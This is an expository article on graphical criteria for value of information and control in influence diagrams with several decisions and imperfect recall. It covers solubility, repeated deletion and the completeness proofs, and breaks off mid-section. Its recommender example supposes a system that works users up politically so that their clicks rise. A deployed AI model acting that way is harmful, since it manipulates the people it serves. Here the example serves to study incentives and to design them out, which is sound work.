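# Value of information and control in influence diagrams with several decisions and imperfect recall

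## Decisions, observations and memory in an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for chance events, an agent's choices and the outcomes the agent cares about. Its arrows show what depends on what, and what the agent knows at each choice. Howard and Matheson introduced these diagrams in 1981 as a compact notation. More recently, researchers have used them to study AI systems. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) cites such work on fairness, on reward learning and on whether people can redirect a system once it is running.

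Most of that work relies on graphical criteria, which are tests that require only the graph, not the probabilities or payoffs. The basic one tests whether the agent could ever gain by observing a particular variable. Others test, for instance, whether it could gain by controlling one. Researchers have exact criteria for both questions when the agent makes a single decision. With several decisions, the answers depend heavily on what the agent remembers from one decision to the next, and for some kinds of forgetting no test is yet known to be exact.

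### A small example

One of two pumps in a plant is leaking, with equal probability for each. In the morning, a technician learns which pump is leaking and hangs a red or green tag on the door. By evening, the technician remembers nothing from the morning, sees only the tag, and shuts down one pump. Shutting down the leaking pump is worth 1, and shutting down the other is worth 0.

The diagram for this has four nodes. L, the leaking pump, is a chance node, the tag D₁ and the shutdown D₂ are decision nodes, and U is a utility node. No arrow may leave a utility node, and if a diagram has several, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum. The arrows are L → D₁ → D₂ → U and L → U. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value can depend on the node the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes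 from when deciding, and can act on it. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies the same graph with a coin flip in place of the pumps.

A model adds numbers to the graph: a range of values for every variable, and a probability distribution for each chance and utility node given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The decisions get no distribution, because the agent supplies it. A decision rule gives the probability of each action for each observation at one decision, and a policy π is one rule for every decision. Once the technician has a policy, everything has a probability:

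P_π(l, d₁, d₂, u) = P(l) · π₁(d₁ | l) · π₂(d₂ | d₁) · P(u | l, d₂)

The expected utility of the policy is the average of u under this distribution, and an optimal policy makes it as large as possible.

This example has four deterministic rules for the tag (always red, always green, red for the left pump and green for the right, or the reverse) and four for the shutdown, which makes sixteen deterministic policies. Two of them earn 1, because the tag tracks the leak and the technician reads it correctly. In another two, the tag tracks the leak but the technician reads it backwards, so they earn 0. The other twelve earn 0.5, because the tag does not depend on the leak or the shutdown does not depend on the tag. Randomising would not help. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows that some deterministic policy always does at least as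 well as a given randomised one, unless the agent has to use one shared rule at several decisions.

### What an observation is worth

Value of information goes back to a 1966 paper by Howard. For a variable X and a decision D, it is the difference between two maxima:

VoI = (max over π of expected utility with the arrow X → D) − (max over π of expected utility without it)

If the agent does not observe X in the original diagram, the analyst first adds an arrow from X to D. This works only when X is not a descendant of D, because otherwise the arrow would create a cycle. An observation is material in a given model if its value of information is positive. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, describes a material observation as one that changes what the agent does and so improves the decision.

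Seeing the tag in the evening is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the technician, and so is seeing the leak in the morning. If the technician sees the tag, also remembering the leak in the evening would be worth nothing, because the tag already allows a perfect score.

Both maxima range over whole policies, so the value of an observation is the loss in expected utility that remains after every decision has adjusted to its absence. Suppose the technician does remember the leak, so that the diagram also has the arrow L → D₂. One optimal policy still uses the tag. The technician hangs a red tag if the leak is on the left, and follows the tag in the evening. If the morning observation, L → D₁, were removed and the evening rule stayed the same, the technician would be following an uninformative tag and expected utility would fall to 0.5. But the definition lets the evening rule change too. The technician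 can ignore the tag and rely on memory, which keeps expected utility at 1, so the morning observation has a value of zero.

### d-separation

Graphical criteria need a way to tell from arrows alone that one variable carries no information about another. The standard test is d-separation, which looks at the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows while tracing them. Three patterns can occur along a path:

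- Chain, A → B → C: A is informative about C until one learns B.
- Fork, A ← B → C: A and C are related through their common cause until one learns B.
- Collider, A → B ← C: A and C are unrelated until one learns B, or something that B affects.

Two independent variables can become dependent once the value of a collider, a variable they both influence, is known. Two fair coin tosses are independent, but anyone who knows whether they match can work out the second from the first.

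A set S of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. Otherwise the path is active. S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, give an example of two variables that share both a cause and an effect. Knowing only the cause d-separates them, but if a consequence of the shared effect is also known, they are no longer d-separated because the path through the collider becomes active.

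### What a graphical criterion claims

D-separation is sound, meaning that if S d-separates A from C in the graph, then A and C are independent given S in every probability distribution that fits the graph. It is also complete, meaning that if S does not d-separate them, they are dependent given S in at least one such distribution. Geiger and colleagues conclude that no method that ignores the numerical probabilities could find further independencies.

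Criteria for value of information can likewise be sound or complete. A criterion is sound if every observation it rules out has zero value in every model with the given graph. It is complete if every observation it doesn't rule out has positive value in at least one such model. Neither property measures how much an observation is worth in a particular model.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with two one-decision graphs. In the first, Z → D → U, the agent sees Z and chooses D, and only D affects U directly. Once D is fixed, Z has no bearing on U, so some optimal rule ignores Z whatever the probabilities and payoffs. This argument no longer holds in the second graph, which adds the arrow Z → U. If Z is a fair coin and the agent earns 1 for guessing it correctly, seeing Z is worth 0.5. In another model with the same graph, U does not vary with Z, and seeing Z is worth nothing. A criterion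 based only on the graph can therefore show at most that Z might matter.

Completeness for value of information does not follow from completeness of d-separation alone. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Agent Incentives* that an active path from an observation to a utility shows only that the two may be statistically dependent. This dependence need not change the expected utility, or what the best policy can achieve. Proving completeness requires constructing a model in which the agent does worse without the observation. With several decisions, the construction must also prevent the other decisions from making up the loss.

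### Memory as an assumption and memory as an arrow

In traditional influence diagrams, the agent is assumed to have perfect recall, meaning that it forgets nothing. Formally, an agent has perfect recall if its decisions can be ordered D₁, …, Dₘ so that at each decision it observes all earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. Under this assumption, the arrows that represent memory are optional, and many diagrams omit them.

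In 2001, Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the assumption of perfect recall in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*. In their limited-memory influence diagrams, the arrows into a decision show exactly what the agent knows when making it. If no arrow runs from an earlier observation, the agent has forgotten it. The older kind of diagram is the special case in which each decision, and everything observed at it, has an arrow into every later decision. Lauritzen and Nilsson allowed missing arrows for practical reasons, because real memory is limited and because a team whose members share only part of what they know can be represented as a single agent that forgets.

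Their running example is a pig breeder who raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet runs an imperfect test and may give an injection, which costs 100 kroner. In month three, a breeder who keeps records knows all three test results and both earlier treatment decisions, which gives 32 possible histories, each of which could call for a different choice. A breeder without records knows only whether the current test is positive or negative. The best policy has an expected utility of 729 kroner with records and 727 without, so all the memory arrows together are worth 2 kroner in this model.

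### Solubility

Forgetting can cost a little money, but it can also do something worse by making the best rule for one decision depend on the rule chosen for another. In the pump example, the technician cannot work out how to read the tag without knowing the morning's rule for hanging it. A technician who sees a red tag should shut down the left pump if red meant left and the right pump if red meant right.

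The pig breeder without records has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the rule for month three is to inject after a positive test. If the breeder never injects in month one, the best rule for month two is also to inject after a positive test, which gives 727, compared with 724 for never injecting. If the breeder always injects in month one, never injecting in month two is better, giving 655, compared with 653 for injecting after a positive test.

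A diagram is soluble if its graph guarantees that one can order the decisions so that this does not happen, and the best rule at each decision does not depend on the rules at earlier ones. The test uses a device that Geiger and colleagues describe for ordinary probability networks: represent the numbers stored at a node as an extra parent of that node. Here each decision Dᵢ gets a new chance-node parent Πᵢ, which stands for the choice of rule at Dᵢ. In the form that van Merwijk and colleagues use, the diagram is soluble if the decisions have an order D₁, …, Dₙ such that, for every i,

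{Πⱼ : j < i} ⊥ U(Dᵢ) | Fa(Dᵢ)

The sign ⊥ means d-separation given what follows the bar. U(Dᵢ) is the set of utility nodes that are descendants of Dᵢ, and Fa(Dᵢ) is Dᵢ together with its parents. The condition means that, given what the agent observes and does at Dᵢ, learning which rules it followed earlier would give no further information about the utilities it can still affect. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, call the same property sufficient recall. They draw an edge between two decisions whenever the rule at one can affect which rule is best at the other, and require that the edges among one agent's decisions form no cycle.

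Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013) prove in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* that perfect recall always passes the test. Any path from an earlier Πⱼ has to go through Dⱼ. If the path leaves Dⱼ along an outgoing arrow, Dⱼ blocks it, because the agent remembers Dⱼ. If the path turns back into a parent of Dⱼ, that parent blocks it, because the agent remembers the parent too.

Some diagrams with forgetting pass as well. Suppose the technician now looks after a single pump on Monday and Tuesday. H₁ and H₂ are its condition on the two days, and D₁ and D₂ are the decisions whether to service it. Each day the technician sees the pump's current condition and nothing else. Monday's condition and Monday's service both affect H₂, and each day's payoff depends on that day's condition and service. The arrows are:

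- H₁ → D₁, H₁ → H₂, D₁ → H₂ and H₂ → D₂
- H₁ → U₁, D₁ → U₁, H₂ → U₂ and D₂ → U₂

On Tuesday the technician has forgotten both H₁ and D₁, so recall is imperfect. Take the decisions in the order D₁, D₂. At D₁ there is no earlier rule to check. At D₂ the only utility the decision can still affect is U₂, and the known set is {H₂, D₂}. H₂ blocks the path Π₁ → D₁ → H₂ → U₂. The path Π₁ → D₁ ← H₁ → H₂ → U₂ is open at the collider D₁, because H₂ is a known descendant of D₁, but H₂ blocks it further along. Every path to U₂ must arrive through H₂ or D₂, and the technician knows both, so the diagram is soluble. The forgotten H₁ and D₁ affect U₂ only through H₂, which the technician observes on Tuesday.

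In the tag example, the arrows are L → D₁ → D₂ → U and L → U, and the test fails for both possible orders of the decisions, so the diagram is insoluble. With the order D₁, D₂, the known set at D₂ is {D₁, D₂}. The path Π₁ → D₁ ← L → U is active because the technician sees the collider D₁ but has forgotten the fork L. With the order reversed, the known set at D₁ is {L, D₁}, and the path Π₂ → D₂ → U is active because D₂ is outside that set. Adding the arrow L → D₂ would make the diagram soluble, since L would then block the first path.

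An influence diagram can also be insoluble without a hidden message of this kind. Milch and Koller describe a film star who picks a restaurant on two nights, a week apart, and gets some utility from picking the same one twice, but cannot remember the first choice on the second night. The best rule for each night depends on the rule for the other, so neither can be chosen first.

The diagram for the breeder without records is also insoluble. Nobody observes the pig's true health, so there is an active path from the rule in any month, through the pig's later health, to the sale price. Lauritzen and Nilsson make the diagram soluble by letting the breeder see the previous month's health, test result and treatment at each decision, while still forgetting anything older. This is unrealistic because a real breeder cannot see the pig's true health.

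If a diagram fails the test, at least one model with its graph has entangled decisions, but not necessarily all of them do. Even in an insoluble diagram, a particular decision may have a best rule that doesn't depend on the rules for the others. For the breeder without records, injecting after a positive test is a best rule for month three whatever the rules for the first two months.

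## The criteria for an agent that makes one decision

An agent that makes a single decision has no earlier decisions to remember, so its diagram is always soluble. For this case, Everitt and colleagues proved sound and complete criteria for four properties: value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives. Value of information and value of control come from decision analysis, where they help people decide what to investigate or change. Everitt and colleagues introduced the other two to predict how an AI system will behave if it becomes good at maximising a given objective.

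The single-decision case can also cover agents that act repeatedly. A classifier makes a separate decision for each input, and one can model an agent that acts over many steps as making one decision, the choice of its whole policy.

One of the paper's running examples is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to maximise clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want the system to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. O₁ stands for the user's original opinions, M for the system's model of those opinions, D for the posts it shows, O₂ for the user's opinions after seeing them, and U for clicks. The arrows are:

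- O₁ → M → D
- O₁ → O₂ and D → O₂
- O₂ → U and D → U

### Observing and responding

The test for value of information is whether X is requisite in the diagram that includes the arrow X → D. X is requisite if, in that diagram, D and the agent's other observations do not d-separate X from the utilities that D can affect.

M passes the test because the path M ← O₁ → O₂ → U is active when only D is known. O₁ also passes, because with the arrow O₁ → D added, the known set is {D, M}, which leaves the path O₁ → O₂ → U active. If the system saw O₁, however, M would have no value, since every path from M to U goes through O₁ or D. The test does not apply to O₂ because O₂ is a descendant of D.

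To prove soundness, suppose the agent has an optimal policy and a nonrequisite observation Z. Let the agent act as if it always saw the same value z, where z is any value that Z takes with positive probability. Its expected utility stays the same, because Z is independent of the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and the other observations. The agent can ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once in this way. Deleting their arrows into D gives the minimal reduction, and with one decision a single round of deletions is enough. In the recommender, the only observation is requisite, so the minimal reduction is the original graph.

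Response incentives concern which variables the decision depends on, including those the agent never sees. A policy responds to X if changing X from outside would change the decision in at least some circumstances. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. X can have a response incentive exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D. O₁ and M meet this criterion, but O₂ does not because it comes after the decision.

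O₁ and M pass both tests, but a variable can pass one and fail the other. In the paper's other example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the applicant's education and later grade. Gender affects none of these, so it is nonrequisite. Race cannot have value of information, because the predictor already sees the school. It can have a response incentive, because the path from race through school to the prediction remains in the minimal reduction. If the university hides the school from the predictor, race can have value of information, because seeing it could improve the predictions. It can no longer have a response incentive, because it has no path to the decision.

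Everitt and colleagues link response incentives to counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's sensitive attribute would not change the decision about them. They prove that every optimal policy violates this requirement exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

### Value of control and the power to use it

Value of control is the most an agent could gain if it could also choose how X behaves:

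VoC = (max over π and g of expected utility when X follows g) − (max over π of expected utility)

Here g is a new rule for X that can depend only on X's parents. Positive value of control is possible exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility. The test uses the reduction because controlling X has no value if X influences utility only through an ignorable observation. In the grade example, the original graph has a directed path from gender to accuracy through the prediction, but the reduction removes this path by deleting the arrow from gender to the prediction.

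In the earlier game of guessing a fair coin, seeing the coin is worth 0.5. Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that controlling the coin would be worth the same, since a player who cannot see it could always place it heads up and guess heads.

But the player's guess has no effect on the coin. Value of control measures what the agent would gain from controlling a variable, whether or not it can. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it could not cause it.

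An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent's own decision can do the influencing. Let X_d be the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some observation and some alternative decision d, every optimal policy π* satisfies

E_π*[U with X set to X_d | observation] ≠ E_π*[U | observation]

On the left-hand side, X takes the value it would have if the agent had chosen d, while the actual decision still has its effects along every path that avoids X.

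Suppose that apolitical posts always get the recommender 3 clicks and leave the user calm. Political posts work the user up, and they get 5 clicks from a worked-up user but only 1 from a calm one. The best choice is political posts, for 5 clicks. If the recommender showed political posts but the user had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, clicks would fall to 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on O₂. If political posts also got 5 clicks from calm users, the recommender would still show them and still work users up. But clicks would stay at 5 even with the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, so there would be no instrumental control incentive on O₂, and the change in opinions would be a side effect.

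The graphical test is whether there is a directed path from D through X to a utility. The table shows the results for the recommender, where "yes" means that some model with this graph has the property.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions, O₁ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| System's model, M | yes | yes | yes | no |
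| Later opinions, O₂ | does not apply | no | yes | yes |

The system might do better if users had started out with different opinions, or if its model of them were more accurate. Its choice of posts can't change either of these, but it can change O₂. Any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the test for value of control, because value of control requires only the second half of the path. In a particular model, though, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. With the first set of click numbers, the value of control over O₂ is zero because the posts already produce the opinions that the system would have chosen.

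Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. By contrast, variables that are not d-separated are known to be dependent in almost all models with the graph. A similar result for incentives would make it more informative to find that a graph allows one.

A "no" is more useful to a designer because it holds in every model. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from O₂ to the utility, and so removes any instrumental control incentive on O₂. The method works only if the predictions leave out the effects of earlier posts. Carey adds that the posts may still shift opinions as a side effect.

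*MONA* (2025) applies the test to single actions within longer tasks. It analyses a training method that optimises each action for its immediate reward and for approval, but not for later rewards. For a given action, an agent trained this way can have an instrumental control incentive on the state that the action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can have one on every later state and reward.

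All these concepts except value of information require the arrows to represent causes. Suppose D is 0 or 1, X copies D, and U = X + D. A second diagram, without the arrow X → U and with U = 2D, gives the same probabilities under every policy. The best decision in both is D = 1, with a utility of 2. Holding X at 0 lowers the utility to 1 in the first diagram and leaves it at 2 in the second, so only the first has an instrumental control incentive on X.

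### Why the tests are complete

The models that prove completeness are simplest for instrumental control incentives. Each variable after D on a path from D through X to U copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. The only optimal decision is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it has under D = 0, the utility would be 0.

An observation X can have value of information for a decision D only if the graph contains two paths to a utility U: a directed path from D, called the control path, and a path from X that is active given D and the other observations, called the info path. Both paths exist whenever X is requisite.

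If the info path has no collider, one fair bit is enough. It starts at X, or at a common cause of X and U, and every other variable on the info path copies it. Variables on the control path copy D. U is 1 if the values arriving along the two paths match, and 0 otherwise. In the recommender, the info path for M is M ← O₁ → O₂ → U and the control path is D → U. Let O₁ be a fair bit, let M and O₂ copy it, and let U be 1 if D = O₂. A system that sees M can copy it and get a utility of 1. Without M, its choice is independent of O₁, so its expected utility is 0.5 whatever it does. If the two paths meet before U, the values are compared at the variable where they meet, and later variables copy the result.

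Copying fails if the info path has a collider, because the variables on either side of it start out independent. The smallest such case has the info path X → W ← Q → U. The agent observes X and W but not Q, and U is 1 if D = Q. Let X and Q be independent fair bits, and let W be their exclusive-or, written W = X ⊕ Q, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. There are four equally likely cases:

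| X | Q | W = X ⊕ Q | X ⊕ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column always equals Q, so an agent that chooses D = X ⊕ W earns 1. Without X, the agent sees only W. For each value of W, Q is 0 in one of the two possible cases and 1 in the other, so the agent earns 0.5, and X is worth 0.5. W is also worth 0.5, since X alone gives no information about Q.

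Longer info paths use more bits. In the path X → W₁ ← A → W₂ ← Q → U, let W₁ = X ⊕ A and W₂ = A ⊕ Q. Both colliders equal 1 if X = 1, A = 0 and Q = 1, but also if X = 0, A = 1 and Q = 0, so an agent that sees only the colliders cannot determine Q. An agent that also sees X can compute Q as X ⊕ W₁ ⊕ W₂, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. With any number of colliders, the agent recovers Q by taking the exclusive-or of X with all of them. If it does not observe a collider directly, it observes one of the collider's descendants, and the variables in between copy the collider's value.

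Carey, Lee and Evans present the construction in this form, with bits. Everitt and colleagues instead use −1 and 1 and multiply them, which has the same effect as exclusive-or and leaves 0 free to stand for a blank signal. In their version, U is D times the hidden value, so U is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

The blank signal also helps prove the criterion for a response incentive. Suppose X lies upstream of a requisite observation. Let X normally equal 1, and multiply the signal by X on its way to the agent. The best policy then has expected utility 1. Setting X to 0 blanks the signal, so the decision is independent of the hidden value and the expected utility is 0. The decision must therefore have changed, which means that every optimal policy responds to X. If X is normally 0 instead, the best policy has expected utility 0, but an agent that could set X to 1 would get 1, so X has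 positive value of control. The proof for value of control is simpler if X has a path to the utility that avoids D. Let X normally equal 0, and let the variables on the path copy it. The agent then gains 1 by setting X to 1.

All these models require choosing a function for every variable on the paths except D. With one decision this is always possible, because the other variables are all chance or utility nodes. If a second decision D₂ lies on the control path, no model can force D₂ to copy D, because the agent chooses the rule at D₂. The figure of 0.5 without the observation also assumes that only D's rule can vary. Van Merwijk and colleagues show that if the agent also observes X at D₂, it can match the bit there without relying on D.

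## Testing which observations can matter in a soluble diagram

When an agent makes several decisions, an observation at the first may look useful only because the agent takes the first decision into account at the second. If the agent can ignore the first decision at the second, the observation may lose its use as well. One round of tests can miss this, so the criterion that Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000 repeats the test after every deletion:

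1. Pick an arrow X → D into a decision and test whether X ⊥ U(D) | Fa(D) \ {X}.
2. If this holds, X is nonrequisite for D. Delete the arrow and start again on the smaller graph.
3. If it fails for every remaining arrow into a decision, stop.

The known set, Fa(D) \ {X}, contains D and its observations other than X. The test is the same as for a single decision, with the other decisions treated as chance nodes. The graph that remains when no more information links can be removed is the minimal reduction.

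### An arrow that becomes deletable

Suppose the technician remembers in the evening which pump is leaking, and that the two tags cost different amounts. L is the leaking pump, D₁ the tag, U₁ the cost of the tag, D₂ the shutdown and U₂ its payoff. The arrows are:

- L → D₁, D₁ → U₁ and D₁ → D₂
- L → D₂, L → U₂ and D₂ → U₂

The procedure needs four tests:

| Arrow | Utilities the decision can affect | Known set | Result |
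|---|---|---|---|
| L → D₁ | U₁, U₂ | {D₁} | L → U₂ is active, so keep |
| D₁ → D₂ | U₂ | {L, D₂} | L or D₂ blocks every path, so delete |
| L → D₁ | U₁ | {D₁} | D₁ blocks every path, so delete |
| L → D₂ | U₂ | {D₂} | L → U₂ is active, so keep |

In the second test, the path D₁ → D₂ ← L → U₂ is open at the collider D₂, but L blocks it.

L → D₁ remains after the first test because the tag can still affect U₂ through the shutdown. Once D₁ → D₂ is removed, the tag can affect only its own cost, which does not depend on the leak, so the technician should hang the cheaper tag whichever pump is leaking.

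Nilsson and Lauritzen give an example with four decisions and perfect recall. The first and third decisions are nonrequisite for the fourth. Once their arrows into the fourth are deleted, the third decision can affect only one utility node, and the first becomes nonrequisite for the third. Nilsson and Lauritzen delete these arrows to save computation. The largest group of variables their method must handle together here has four members, compared with six for a standard method applied to the original diagram.

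For a soluble diagram, a single pass backwards from the last decision in the solution order is enough. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that a requisite arrow into that last decision stays requisite whatever other arrows the procedure deletes. The analyst can therefore finish testing the arrows into that decision, treat it as a chance node and move to the one before. In the tag example, an analyst working in the opposite direction would test L → D₁ first, keep it and never return to it.

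An insoluble diagram has no such order, but *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) notes that repeated deletion still takes only polynomial time. Finding an optimal policy can be much harder. The paper's exact algorithm is efficient on many diagrams but takes exponential time on many others.

### Why a deleted arrow has no value

Suppose X is nonrequisite for D. If we fix the rules that any optimal policy uses at all the other decisions, those decisions behave like chance nodes and D is the only decision left. By the argument for a single decision, some rule at D ignores X and does at least as well as the current one. Deleting X → D therefore leaves the best expected utility unchanged. The same is true of every later deletion, so the original graph G and its minimal reduction G* have the same best expected utility.

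The value of X, however, is defined by removing X → D alone and leaving every other arrow in place. That graph contains all the arrows of G*, and G contains all of its arrows. An extra observation can't lower the maximum, because the agent is free to ignore it. So

max in G* ≤ max in G without X → D ≤ max in G = max in G*

and all of these are equal. X has zero value for D whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Nothing in this argument requires solubility, so the procedure is sound for insoluble diagrams too.

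### Why the order of deletion does not matter

If two arrows are both nonrequisite, deleting one leaves the other nonrequisite. When they lead into different decisions, this holds because the deletion leaves the known set at the other decision unchanged, opens no new paths and gives that decision no new utilities to affect.

The case of two observations X and Y of the same decision is harder, because deleting the arrow from a nonrequisite Y removes Y from the known set and could unblock a path from X to a utility. Any path unblocked this way must pass through Y, and the part of the path from Y to the utility must be active. X is not on that part, so knowing X cannot block it. Y must therefore have been requisite, which contradicts the assumption that it was nonrequisite.

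If the analyst can delete an arrow now, they can therefore still delete it after deleting others. Lauritzen and Nilsson use this to prove by induction that every diagram, soluble or not, has exactly one minimal reduction.

Deleting observations because they have zero value in one model is less safe. Suppose two gauges both show a hidden fair bit exactly, and the agent earns 1 for guessing the bit. An agent that has one gauge gains nothing from the other, but deleting both lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.5. The graphical test keeps both arrows because the gauges might be noisy in another model, where a second reading would help.

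Deletion also keeps a soluble diagram soluble, and any optimal policy for the reduced diagram is optimal for the original. Lauritzen and Nilsson apply this to a version of the pig example where the breeder also sees the previous month's health, test result and treatment. Someone who knows last month's true health learns nothing more from last month's test, so the procedure deletes the arrows from the old tests. The best policy in the reduced diagram earns 732 kroner. The breeder without records has less information and so cannot earn more than this, which is 5 kroner above the 727 already found.

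Deletion can make an insoluble diagram soluble. Lauritzen and Nilsson give a variant in which the breeder sees the first month's test result in month three instead of month two. That diagram is insoluble, but its minimal reduction is soluble.

### When a surviving arrow can have value

For more than twenty years, the criterion was known to be sound for several decisions but not known to be complete. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it is complete for chance variables in soluble diagrams. They showed that, for any arrow X → D from a chance variable to a decision in a soluble graph, the minimal reduction contains the arrow if and only if X has positive value for D in some model with that graph.

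A surviving arrow may have value only in some models. In the tag diagram, L → D₂ survives, but with two pumps and free tags, as in the original example, remembering the leak is worth nothing. Now suppose there are three pumps, each equally likely to be leaking, and still only two colours. A technician who relies on the tag can choose at most two different pumps in the evening, one for each colour, and so shuts down the right one with probability at most 2/3. A technician who remembers the leak always shuts down the right one, so the memory is worth 1/3. The proof of the theorem shows how to build a model in which any given surviving arrow has value.

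The theorem requires X to be a chance variable. In the diagram D₁ → D₂ → U with the extra arrow D₁ → U, the test keeps the arrow D₁ → D₂ because D₁ affects U directly. But observing D₁ has no value in any model, because the agent can choose the best pair of actions in advance.

Solubility matters most when the analyst adds an arrow to test whether the agent should observe a new variable, because the theorem applies only if the graph is soluble with that arrow in place. Suppose the technician does not see the leak, so that the arrows are D₁ → D₂ → U and L → U. This diagram has perfect recall and is soluble. Adding L → D₁, to test whether the technician should look at the pumps in the morning, produces the original tag diagram, which is insoluble. The test does not rule out the new arrow, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the arrow can have value. In this case it can, since direct calculation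 gave a value of 0.5.

Adding L → D₂ as well would restore solubility, but it would change the question, because the technician would then remember in the evening the result of the morning inspection.

If an added arrow is deleted, its value is zero, even in an insoluble diagram. If it survives in an insoluble diagram, it may or may not have value. For these diagrams, Carey and colleagues have proved only that some of the conditions in a proposed criterion are necessary.

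Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their criterion to an AI system that receives a suggested action from a human at each step and sees nothing else when it chooses its own action. The criterion deletes no arrows, so they conclude that the suggestions can have value. They present this as a formal version of an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from a human's orders.

If each state of the environment also depends on the previous state, this diagram is insoluble, because the system's earlier actions affect later rewards through states it never sees. A simple model also shows, without the theorem, that seeing a suggestion can have value. Suppose the human wants either 0 or 1 throughout, with equal probability, and always suggests the one they want. The system earns 1 at each step if its action matches. If it doesn't see the suggestion at one step, it has no other information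 about what the human wants and earns 0.5 on average at that step, so seeing the suggestion is worth 0.5.

### Earlier criteria

In 1998, Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published a criterion for redundant observations for agents with perfect recall. According to Lauritzen and Nilsson, their condition is the same as nonrequisiteness when the diagram has a single utility node.

In the same year, Shachter proposed a faster method, also for perfect recall. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) describes it as a ball that bounces through the graph along active paths. The ball starts from the utilities that the last decision can affect, and the algorithm marks every observation the ball reaches as requisite. Those observations then become extra starting points for the preceding decision. With perfect recall, the agent knows more at each later decision, so the algorithm can continue from the previous step instead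 of starting again. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

This method can mark observations that don't matter. In one of Shachter's examples, a person sees some historical data, designs an experiment, and later sees the true state of the world before acting. The design affects the experiment's result and cost, while the benefit depends on the state and the act. Since the person will know the state before acting, the experiment is pointless. The best design is therefore the cheapest, and the historical data can't change that.

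The algorithm still marks the historical data as requisite for the design because they help predict the state, which it marked as requisite for the act. Shachter acknowledges that if the total utility is a sum, the data matter here for calculating the value of the best policy but not for choosing the design. Repeated deletion removes the data as well. The state makes every other observation nonrequisite for the act, so the arrows from those observations to the act are deleted. The design can then affect only the cost, which makes the data nonrequisite for the design.

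In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013, first presented in 1999), Nielsen and Jensen found the same fault in another small diagram. They call an observation required for a decision if, in some model, the best choice depends on it. To find required observations, they first identify the utilities relevant to the decision, including those it affects through later decisions. They then check for active paths from an observation to those utilities, or to something the agent needs to know at a later decision.

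Nielsen and Jensen claimed that these rules are complete. Theirs was the only attempt before 2022 at a completeness result for diagrams with several decisions. To support the claim that every observation the rules pick out is required in some model, they generalised from sample models for small diagrams.

Everitt and colleagues found two problems. The first is that Nielsen and Jensen's condition includes the observation being tested in the known set. Any variable is trivially d-separated from everything else once it is known, so the condition, read literally, would rule out the applicant's high school in the grade example, even though the school helps predict the grade. Replacing the tested observation with the decision in the known set fixes this.

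The second problem is more serious, because the argument relies on the false assumption that an active path guarantees value. Suppose an agent earns 1 for choosing D = 1, plus the proceeds of a bet. X reveals whether the bet will pay exactly 1, or either 0 or 2 with equal probability. X changes the distribution of the agent's utility but not its expected value. If X instead reveals whether the bet will pay 0 or 1, it also changes the expected utility. In both cases, the best choice is D = 1 whatever X reveals, so observing X has no value.

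Nielsen and Jensen's criterion was nevertheless right about chance variables. Lauritzen and Nilsson report that, under perfect recall, repeated deletion removes exactly the arrows from observations that are not required in Nielsen and Jensen's sense. Repeated deletion also agrees with Shachter's 1999 definition of requisite observations. Since every diagram with perfect recall is soluble, the 2022 theorem supplies the missing proof.

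### Software

Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) introduced *PyCID*, an open-source Python library for building and analysing influence diagrams. Its first test for value of information handled only one decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues report that they added the test for several decisions in 2022.

The documentation page for release 0.8.2 of *PyCID*, the Causal Incentives project's library, still describes the incentive tools as covering diagrams with a single decision. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the library's last code change as September 2023.

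The tag diagram with remembered leaks is a quick check for any implementation, because a program that tests each arrow only once, starting with the morning decision, will wrongly keep L → D₁.

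## Why the soluble criterion is complete

To prove completeness, we must build a model in which X has value for D for each arrow X → D that survives repeated deletion. The matching game used for a single decision is not always enough when there are several decisions.

### A matching game that fails

Carey and colleagues show the difficulty in a diagram with these arrows:

- X → D₁ → V → D₂ → U
- V → W ← Q, W → D₂ and Q → U
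- X → D₂ and X → U

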